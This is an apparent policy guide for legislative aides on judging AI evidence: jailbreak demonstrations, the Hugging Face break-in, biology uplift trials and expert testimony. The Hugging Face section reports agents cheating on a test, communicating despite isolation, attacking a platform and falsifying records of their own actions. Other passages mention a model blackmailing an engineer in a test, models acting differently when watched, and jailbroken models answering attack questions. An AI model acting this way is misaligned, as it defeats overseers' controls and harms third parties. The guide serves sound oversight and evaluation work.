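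Software that detects machine-written text is a poor defense. Kreps and Kriner mention tools that are close to 90 percent accurate. If an office received 1,000 emails about an AI bill and 100 were fake, a tool that was right 90 percent of the time about both kinds would flag 90 fakes and 90 emails from real constituents. Many real constituents also now use AI to help them write.

Phoning a sample works better. If an intern picks 20 senders at random, reaches them all, and every one confirms sending the letter, probably fewer than one in seven of the letters are fake. With a higher share of fakes, all 20 would confirm less than 5 percent of the time. The same method works for a list of "300 local engineers" against a bill. The intern can also ask what each engineer works on and who sent them the text.

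## Weighing demonstrations, incidents and trials

Besides surveys and signatures, which show what people believe about AI, visitors bring legislative aides evidence of what AI systems do. A demonstration shows that something can happen, an incident shows that it has happened, and a controlled trial measures how much difference AI makes by comparing people who are given it with a similar group who are not. Advocates often use one kind of evidence to support a claim that requires another, for example by treating a frightening demonstration as proof that attacks have become easier.

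### A demonstration for the House

On April 22, 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security center on terrorism and technology let House members try AI models with their safeguards removed. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account of the closed session. The researchers explained that models such as Claude and ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, while "abliterated" models have had those refusals disabled. In the center's research, users asked one model of each kind to plan an attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebration. The ordinary model refused, and the modified one gave step-by-step instructions.

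Members could also type in their own questions. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the modified models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. The session made regulating AI seem more urgent to members, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

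The members learned that such models exist, are easy to get and will answer almost anything. An aide can now dismiss any claim that modified models are hypothetical. This doesn't show that the answers would help an attacker, and neither account mentions a comparison with ordinary search. Members of Congress publish their office addresses and announce public events, so a search engine might have found much of what Garbarino saw, though more slowly. Few people in the room could have judged whether the nuclear answer was right, and a confident wrong answer would have looked just as frightening.

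A presenter can also choose what to show. Suppose a model manages a dangerous task once in every 20 attempts. A presenter who tries it 20 times beforehand has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one success to show, and the audience would not see the failures. The researchers reduced this problem by letting members ask their own questions, but they concealed the models' names, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

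Anthropic gave the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos, its most capable model, CyberScoop reported. A company demonstrating its own product has more reason than government researchers do to select the best results. But its claims may be easier to verify, because if a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, the software's owner can confirm it.

An aide who attends a session like this could ask the presenters for one more test. Two people with similar backgrounds would answer the same questions under the same time limit, one using the modified model and the other a search engine. A specialist would grade the answers without knowing which tool each person used. The presenters could report only the scores, so the aide would never need to see an answer about weapons. She will probably have to ask for this test, because a demonstration, like the stories that Schiff and Schiff tested,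 gets attention without a comparison.

The staffer also needs to check which remedy the demonstration supports. A rule requiring safeguards on new products would not remove the modified copies that people have already downloaded.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

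OpenAI was measuring how well agents could hack, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seemed to want to learn how the test scored them more than they wanted the answers. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and they succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated.

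An advocate could truthfully say that most of the agents who talked to one another joined the attack, and a skeptic that no more than a few percent of all the agents did. The 700 agents also don't amount to 700 separate incidents, since they read one another's messages and divided up the work.

People have used this one break-in to support different claims. It proves that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were right about a danger to computer networks, but it is weaker evidence of how common such attacks will be.

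Other lawmakers concentrated on OpenAI's controls. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, asked the company how its models had got around the safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The break-in is strong evidence that the controls failed, but an aide could accept that and still think better engineering would fix the problem.

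Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* goes much further, giving one investigator's personal view that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. This is a forecast about more capable systems. The agents broke rules, cooperated and hid their tracks, as people who fear a loss of control had predicted, but they did so to get a passing score on a test, not to gain lasting power. A skeptic can reasonably say that OpenAI gave them a badly designed goal. Someone more worried can reply that every future system's goal will also be imperfectly designed.

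METR used the incident to argue that independent researchers should be able to look for the root causes of such behavior, a search that could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

METR's own report is good evidence about what the agents did. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its estimate.

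The report is weaker on why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack. OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the investigators did not examine its planned fixes or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable." They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in the drafting. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version posted on a discussion site, wanted investigators to have the same access as crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if companies refuse.

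Sometimes an incident does not show that AI mattered. The suspected gunman in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. If he did, investigators would still have to work out whether the attack would have gone differently without it. Researchers can't answer that kind of question from a single event, so they run trials.

### Do AI models help novices make biological weapons?

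On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks with biosecurity experts. They found that AI tools could supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the steps that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks. He said that extending the trend by two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

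His statement combined a factual claim about 2023 with a forecast for July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic kept the sensitive details private, so senators couldn't check the factual claim. He gave the forecast a date, which most experts don't do, but he didn't put a number on "substantial risk."

Two studies tested models of that period, and both are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had 12 teams, 36 people in all, each plan an attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. The models had their safeguards on and sometimes refused to help.

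The same month, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving half of each group access to GPT-4. The experts with access used a research version that answered risky questions. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. With only 25 people in each half, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

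The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran on its own model in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those written without AI. The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

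When Anthropic released Opus 4 that May, it switched on stricter safeguards. It called this a precaution, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic science education. An advocate who cites this as an admission that Opus 4 *could* help such people overstates Anthropic's claim. Scores for plans written by fewer than 20 people are also weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out the plans.

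### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do the physical work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Without being shown how, they attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials.

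The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the graders didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. They had overestimated both how well novices would do in general and how much AI would help.

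Other measures looked better for AI:

- 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- When the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI got in the way, to 2.62.

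These results deserve some caution. The 21 steps aren't separate pieces of evidence, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four. The researchers chose the combined model after the trial ended. The gap in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if AI made no difference to any of four tasks, four independent tests would have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one significant result.

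Visitors will quote the 5.2 and 6.6 percent to play down the danger, or the 21 steps out of 22 to play it up. An aide who has both sets of figures can see that AI gave novices some help, but that the trial didn't show it helping many more of them finish.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce it. A result that isn't significant may mean that AI doesn't help, or that the trial was too small to show that it does. The range of plausible effects is a better guide to which is true than the significance test alone. For the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues' data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI raising it to 2.6 times the rate without it. The data are therefore good evidence against a tenfold increase, but hardly any against a doubling.

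The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and had calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group. An aide can do a similar calculation. If *p* is the success rate without AI and *q* the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

8.56 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

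The 8.56 in the sample-size formula corresponds to a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If AI really doubles the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the trial needs 8.56 × (0.062 + 0.115) / 0.066², or about 350 people in each group.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | About 70 |
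| 6.6% | 19.8% | About 110 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | About 350 |
| 6.6% | 9.9% | About 1,200 |

Hong and colleagues estimated that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting AI help that doubled a novice's odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if it tripled them. An aide can use those figures to work out how much a null result should change her view. The trial would have found no significant effect 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 percent of the time if AI did nothing. A null result is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if AI does nothing as if it doubles the odds. If she began at 50–50 between those two possibilities, she should end at about 60 percent for "no effect." If she began at 50–50 between no effect and a tripling, she should end at about 78 percent for "no effect."

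Doubling a small number can still matter. If 1,000 people tried, 66 would succeed at the lower rate and 132 at the higher one.

A company that wants a reassuring headline could run a small trial and truthfully announce that it found no significant difference, so an aide's best question is how large an effect the trial could have missed. A group that wants an alarming headline could measure 20 outcomes and publicize the one that stood out. In that case, it is best to ask how many outcomes the group measured and which one it had named in advance.

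### Answers on a screen and work in a laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect with models from the same period. Novices answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups had answered. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

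This study had 57 people, fewer than the laboratory trial, and ten of them did the written questions. A few found some of the answers online. But even the bottom of the range is a large effect, so the study is strong evidence that AI helps novices answer questions. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

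An aide may hear on the same day that AI makes novices four times better at dangerous biology and that it makes no significant difference. Both speakers could be quoting a good study correctly, because the studies measured different tasks. Making a weapon takes laboratory work as well as answers to technical questions.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practical skill that nobody can learn from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial's transcripts for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, and found that the models were often wrong.

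If novices mainly lacked practical skill, better chatbots won't remove that obstacle soon. If bad advice was the main obstacle, it may already be shrinking, because Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. But they measured only the advice, so an aide still can't tell how much better a novice would do with it in a laboratory.

### How quickly a trial goes out of date

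Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial, one of its senior authors wrote for METR (2026). The paper appeared six months after the last session. An aide reading it in December 2026 learns about models that developers have since replaced several times.

A 2025 trial that finds AI has little effect becomes less reassuring with each new model release, whereas a finding that AI tripled novices' success would still apply, because newer models are rarely less capable. Hong and colleagues warned readers not to treat their result as an estimate of the worst case. The senior author also thinks trials may understate what AI can do, since people take time to learn to use it. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though the models could have used one to spot what was going wrong.

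The same author still thinks the result was informative and showed that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from AI's scores on biology tests. The proposed remedy is a new trial about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. A member who wants better evidence could ask for such trials in an appropriations bill, whatever their view of AI safety rules.

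A large effect in a laboratory wouldn't raise the danger to the public by the same amount, because an attacker also needs a motive and materials and has to avoid getting caught. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely.

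### What one company says about its models

Because there is no recent public trial, much of the evidence about late-2026 models comes from the developers' own assessments. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of *new* weapons.

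In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold. It judged the model to be below the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic made the same judgments about Mythos 5.1 on both thresholds, placing it below the higher one "with some uncertainty."

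The claim about novices is considerably stronger than the company's 2025 statement that it could no longer rule out giving such help. The newer claim came within the period Amodei named in 2023, so his forecast looks better than it did after the laboratory trial. But the company that made the forecast also judged the outcome, and it did so without a public laboratory trial of the new model.

Outsiders have found the higher threshold especially hard to check. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of it, but objects that the judgment depended on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check. Even if a dangerous ability would show up in half of all such sessions, three sessions would miss it one time in eight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and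 Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's November judgment that the next version was also below the higher threshold, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

In September, Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have contributed to something dangerous, and it blocked them (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases are poor evidence about novices because the users were scientists. Like the Florida case, they show that someone used AI but not how much it helped.

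A model's capabilities also differ from what the public can get from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Safeguards also inconvenience legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic changed an earlier Fable to reduce false alarms, so that it blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests while still barring work in areas such as virology. To judge whether the change was safe, an aide would also need to know how many of the requests that now get through are harmful.

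### Six questions for any test

An aide doesn't need to know any biology or computer science to ask which model someone tested, who used it, what the task was, what the comparison was, who paid, and what is missing from the public account. Here is how the evidence in this section answers them:

| Question | House demonstration | METR's investigation | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|---|
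| Which model? | Unnamed American and foreign models without safeguards | Several OpenAI models, one of them for internal use | Leading models of mid-2025, filters off |
| Which user? | Members of Congress and the researchers | None; the agents worked on their own | Novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Which task? | Answering questions on a screen | A hacking test, parts of it impossible | Harmless laboratory work over eight weeks |
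| Compared with what? | A model with safeguards, but apparently not a search engine | Nothing | 76 people with only the internet |
| Paid for by whom? | Run by a government research center | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of models | An AI industry body and two foundations |
| What was withheld? | The models' names | Some details that OpenAI considered confidential | Little; the plan and the analysis code are public |

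Industry funding may look like a conflict of interest but turn out to be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped pay for the laboratory trial, represents the companies whose models the researchers tested. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but so did Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats and has no obvious reason to want a reassuring result. Neither group had authority over the design, and the researchers set the main measure before the work began.

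The most useful question is usually what the same person would have found without the model. If nobody has checked, the aide can record that the model answers questions about attacks and leave out any claim that it makes an attack more likely.

In weapons research, the missing details are often too dangerous to publish. Companies also withhold details for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did with evidence in a METR review of its research. In either case, if an independent evaluator has seen the full evidence, the aide can ask whether the evaluator was free to disagree publicly and whether committee staff with security clearances could see the evidence too.

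## Questioning experts in hearings and briefings

Legislative aides can put questions like these to experts at a public hearing or in a private briefing. At a hearing, the legislator the aide works for asks the questions, several experts testify together, and a reporter transcribes everything. In a briefing, the aide can ask whatever she likes, but she usually hears only one side.

### Before and after the hearing

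Before a hearing starts, committee staff settle much of what it can bring out, beginning with a memo to the chair. According to the checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), the memo covers the scope, possible witnesses and political considerations such as the hearing's "message."

Staff then look for witnesses and often interview them. According to the Congressional Research Service's companion guide to arranging witnesses, they sometimes want every reasonable view on the panel and sometimes only particular ones. The majority party controls the list. The minority usually gets its witnesses by informal agreement, and House rules let it insist on calling some on at least one day. Staff can also schedule a witness to speak after someone whose argument they want answered.

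Witnesses normally submit written testimony beforehand. In the House, those who don't represent a government must also disclose related federal grants and foreign government payments from the past 36 months, under a rule that House Science Committee Democrats reproduce for their witnesses. Neither category includes grants from AI companies or private foundations, so staff have to ask about them.

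Members get a briefing book with summaries of the testimony and suggested questions. The best advice in *Framing Questions*, a guide from the government watchdog group POGO, is to write out the likely answers and a follow-up to each. Few members can think of a good follow-up about AI during a five-minute turn.

After the hearing, members can send witnesses written questions for the record (QFRs). Offices often have only a few days to submit them, and witnesses typically get two to four weeks to reply (Research!America, *QFR Backgrounder*, 2026). Senate committees may print the replies with the testimony (Heitshusen, *Senate Committee Hearings*, 2026). QFRs get little attention, but an aide can use them to ask exactly what she wants to know.

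### Who gets invited

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, compiled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. Of the witnesses whose affiliation the researchers could identify, 25 percent came from federal agencies, 17 percent from companies, trade associations and farm groups, 8 percent from think tanks and universities, and 2 percent from labor unions.

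One study counted words that suggest analysis in House hearing transcripts to gauge what kind of information witnesses brought. Agency officials and researchers used the most, and private citizens and religious groups used the fewest. The gap was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. Because the count measures only vocabulary, an expert who is wrong about AI could score as well as one who is right.

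Ban and colleagues then studied when House committees invite more analytical witnesses:

- **No bill yet.** Hearings without a bill attached had larger shares of agency officials, researchers and companies. Hearings on a bill had more unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose support or opposition affects whether it can pass.
- **Divided government.** When the president's party didn't control the House, the agencies' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the researchers' share rose by about two.
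- **Less in-house expertise.** In 1995 Republican leaders closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. The two House committees that had relied on it most might have replaced it with outside experts. Instead, their share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24 percent relative to other committees.

The 1995 result is the least secure, because it concerns only two committees and the same leaders also cut committee staff. The other results suggest what to expect in 2027. The main AI safety bills will have lapsed, so committees may hold early hearings without a bill, which would be a good time for an aide to suggest a researcher for the panel. Democrats will control the House under a Republican president, which should favor researchers slightly, but a two-percentage-point increase is only one more researcher per 50 witnesses.

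Inviting an expert also doesn't guarantee a useful conversation. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, reports that members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, especially those from think tanks and on polarized issues. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, particularly when the witness came from a university.

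### Six Senate hearings on AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. She writes that the technology industry supplied ten of sixteen witnesses, but her table lists all 21. She labels eight as industry only, three as combining industry with academic or ethics work, and two as having left the industry. The industry's share was therefore between 38 and 62 percent, depending on whether one counts witnesses with mixed or former ties, such as Yoshua Bengio, whom she labels as both academic and industry.

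The table includes no labor union, no federal agency and nobody speaking for people who live near data centers. The only government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state, at the hearing on election deepfakes. Few witnesses were skeptical about catastrophe. When Amodei warned about biological weapons in July 2023, the other witnesses were Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Both had signed a letter that year calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and senators had no witness to make the case against worrying.

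Leach found that company witnesses promoted three ideas that senators largely accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies developing it serve American values. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. By July Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, was listing both among AI's "enormously productive uses." Russell estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more without explaining the figure at the hearing. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." People who accept this political forecast can avoid asking whether a pause would be a good idea.

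Leach picked quotations to illustrate each idea and didn't count how often anyone disagreed, so the extent of the agreement depends on her reading. She also believes AI models only copy patterns, which is hard to defend after their mathematical results in 2026, but her complaint that senators let large claims pass without evidence doesn't depend on that view. When every witness agrees on something, an aide should check whether staff invited anyone who disagrees.

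### Two sessions in the House

On June 25, 2025, three witnesses discussed AI with a House committee that studies competition with China. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, Thomas Mahnken runs a defense think tank, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), has several exchanges that needed one more question:

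| Member | Question | Answer | A useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn | In a test, Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Should I be worried? | Clark: No, because AI companies do this research and publish it | How often did it happen, and can you prevent it? |
| Johnson | Would putting safety first slow us down? | Clark: We see no tradeoff so far. Mahnken: "Absolutely" | Will each of you answer the other? |
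| Hinson | How do you manage conflicts of interest, given where some of your team used to work? | Clark: Our goal is to win the race and make reliable technology | Which decisions do those people stay out of? |
| Khanna | Should outside checks be mandatory for some high-risk uses? | Clark: It's too early, and we need agreed tests first | What should Congress do if nobody agrees on tests? |

Clark told Dunn how the public would hear about a problem, but not why the problem was under control. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for months and then change. Clark said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a model for that kind of hidden behavior. This narrower question got a specific answer, although Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better."

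Johnson did best, because he put the same question to two witnesses and exposed a disagreement. Clark had seen no tradeoff when he compared AI safety to airbags, which help to sell cars. But he later told Khanna that mandatory checks raised the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible," which sounds like one. The two answers may be compatible, since a safety feature can attract customers while a compulsory test delays the product. An aide who compared them would still have had a good question for the record.

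Khanna also asked when the tests should be ready, and Clark said ideally within a year. An aide who wrote that down had a reason to call Anthropic in June 2026, when Amodei called for independent testing. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an advanced system, one of the most direct questions on that risk. She had run out of time, so she asked for the answers in writing.

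The House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on April 16, 2026 was looser. Members raised deepfake pornography, the war with Iran, energy use and chatbots that handle government data, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office. Representative Eli Crane asked whether any panelist believed the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work.

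Atkinson's addition is more informative than his verdict because it shows an aide what someone who doesn't expect disaster still considers uncertain. The report doesn't give a probability or a reason for his confidence. A question to the whole panel also lets anyone stay silent. Crane would have learned more by asking each panelist for a probability, then asking those with the highest and lowest answers to explain the difference.

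### Briefings behind closed doors

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on their new models' hacking abilities and what these meant for critical infrastructure. A committee aide told Axios that the sessions also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it briefs congressional staff regularly. Garbarino, the Homeland Security chair, said such contacts help make sure Congress "is asking the right questions."

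He has a point, since companies can't describe an unfixed security flaw in public, and staff can ask basic questions in private without embarrassing anyone. But the companies briefed staff separately, and Axios did not report that any critic took part. A rival expert may know which test a company left out. Even in the same room, OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to challenge each other on some points, since neither gains by telling Congress that such models are less powerful than they seem. A security engineer from an electric utility would have more reason to say so.

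Secrecy makes the gap harder to fill afterwards. An aide can't describe a classified claim to a professor, and outsiders can't see whether a company told two committees different things.

Stories told in private meetings sometimes come up in public. At the 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi built a question around a story Clark had told members at an earlier meeting, about giving Claude his diary entries from after his child's birth and asking what he had left out. Members can easily remember a visitor's best anecdote longer than the rest of a briefing, and Clark had chosen this one.

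An aide can arrange a second briefing from someone with opposing interests, or from a government tester with the right clearance, and put the same written questions to both briefers. After an unclassified meeting, she can email the visitor a list of the claims she heard and ask for corrections. That gives her a written record to show a rival expert.

### Three questions for any expert

No member at the 2025 hearing asked a witness to give the strongest argument for the opposing view or to say what would change the witness's mind. Staff can ask both questions when they interview possible witnesses before a hearing.

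**"What is the best argument against your view?"** An expert who knows the field can give an answer that opponents would recognize as their own argument. An expert worried about losing control of AI might say that developers have fixed many failures as they appeared, and that the agents in the July break-in were pursuing a badly designed goal. A skeptic might say that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, so good test results may mean less than they seem to. A skeptic who says only that the other side has watched too many movies either doesn't know the opposing argument or is counting on the aide not to know it.

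Witnesses rehearse, and Hobnob Blog's tips on testifying recommend bringing a book of prepared answers to likely questions. A coached witness can recite a strong opposing argument without taking it seriously, or choose a weaker one that he knows how to rebut. The aide can send the witness's version to a rival and ask whether it is fair. She can also ask the witness which part of it he can't answer.

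**"What evidence would change your mind?"** This shows whether the expert's view depends on anything that could turn out differently. An aide can check the answer with a little arithmetic. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent and says that a certain alarming test result would raise it to 40. He thinks there is a 25 percent chance of seeing that result within a year. If *x* is his estimate should the year pass without it, then

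0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × *x* = 20

so *x* is about 13 percent. If he says that a quiet year would leave him at 20, his numbers don't fit together. Without any arithmetic, the aide can ask, "And if that doesn't happen, will you be less worried?"

When asked what evidence would change their mind, a coached witness can evade the question by naming something that will never happen, such as a proof that AI is perfectly safe. The aide should ask for an event that could occur before the next Congress ends, and record the answer with its date. An honest expert may reply that nothing in that time would be decisive, because the danger concerns systems that don't exist yet. The aide then knows not to wait for new evidence before advising on a vote.

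**"Will you answer this person in writing?"** The aide copies a claim from one witness's testimony into a written question for the record (QFR) to a rival witness, then sends the reply to the first witness. After the 2025 hearing, she could have asked Mahnken which safety rules would slow American companies and by how much, then asked Clark to respond. After two rounds, the aide can often tell whether the witnesses disagree about a fact, a forecast, the wording of a bill or how much risk is acceptable.

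Lawyers and press officers may write the replies, and the usual way to evade a question is to answer a slightly different one at length. This is obvious when each question asks for only one thing, especially if it begins, "Yes, no or don't know." If an answer contains a checkable fact, it matters little who drafted it, because the organization has put its name to it. Delay is harder to deal with. A reply that arrives after the vote is useless, so the aide should ask to have it before the committee takes up the bill and tell her boss if it doesn't come. She can email the same question to an expert who never testified, though that answer won't go into the hearing record.

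## Asking for neutral advice

A witness who replies in writing still has a side in the debate. An aide can take the same question to people who work for Congress or the government, whose salaries don't depend on the answer. They are slower than lobbyists and won't tell her how her boss should vote.

| Source | What an aide can get | Usual wait | What it won't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service (CRS) | A published report, a call with an analyst, or a confidential memo for one office | None for a report, often a day or so for a call, days to weeks for a memo | Recommend a position |
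| Government Accountability Office (GAO) technology assessment | A long public study with policy options | Often a year or more | Choose among the options |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Published tests of some AI models, perhaps a briefing | None for a published test | Test a model because one office asked |

### What they can answer

CRS belongs to the Library of Congress and works only for Congress. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 140 people, including current and former staff. Participants knew CRS analysts for compiling research quickly and for knowing what Congress had already tried.

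So CRS is a good place to ask how a bill's audit rule would fit with existing law, or what happened when Congress required licenses for another technology. It can help less with whether an AI system could escape its developer's control. An analyst would summarize the disagreement fairly, much as the International AI Safety Report does, but the aide would still have to choose between the experts. CRS analysts also work largely from published sources, and companies publish little about models they haven't released.

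An office may not get neutral advice if it asks only for support for a position it already holds. An aide who asks CRS for evidence that AI agents are out of control will get some, but she would learn more by asking for the best evidence on each side. She should also be wary when a visitor hands her a memo that CRS wrote for another office. Offices decide whether to release these memos, and they mostly release the ones that help their case.

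GAO's audits of federal programs make recommendations, but its technology assessments only list policy options with their advantages and drawbacks. GAO puts requests from committee leaders ahead of those from individual members, so an aide in a personal office usually needs a committee's chair or senior minority member to make the request. A study that began in January 2027 might not appear until 2028. In an April 2025 assessment of generative AI, GAO said it was hard to be definite about the risks, partly because developers don't disclose some key technical information.

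The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the government, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones. No lobbyist paid for those tests, and the center is independent of any one company, but it answers to the Commerce Secretary, who presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. An aide should therefore read the center's test results before the press release.

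### How far staff trust them

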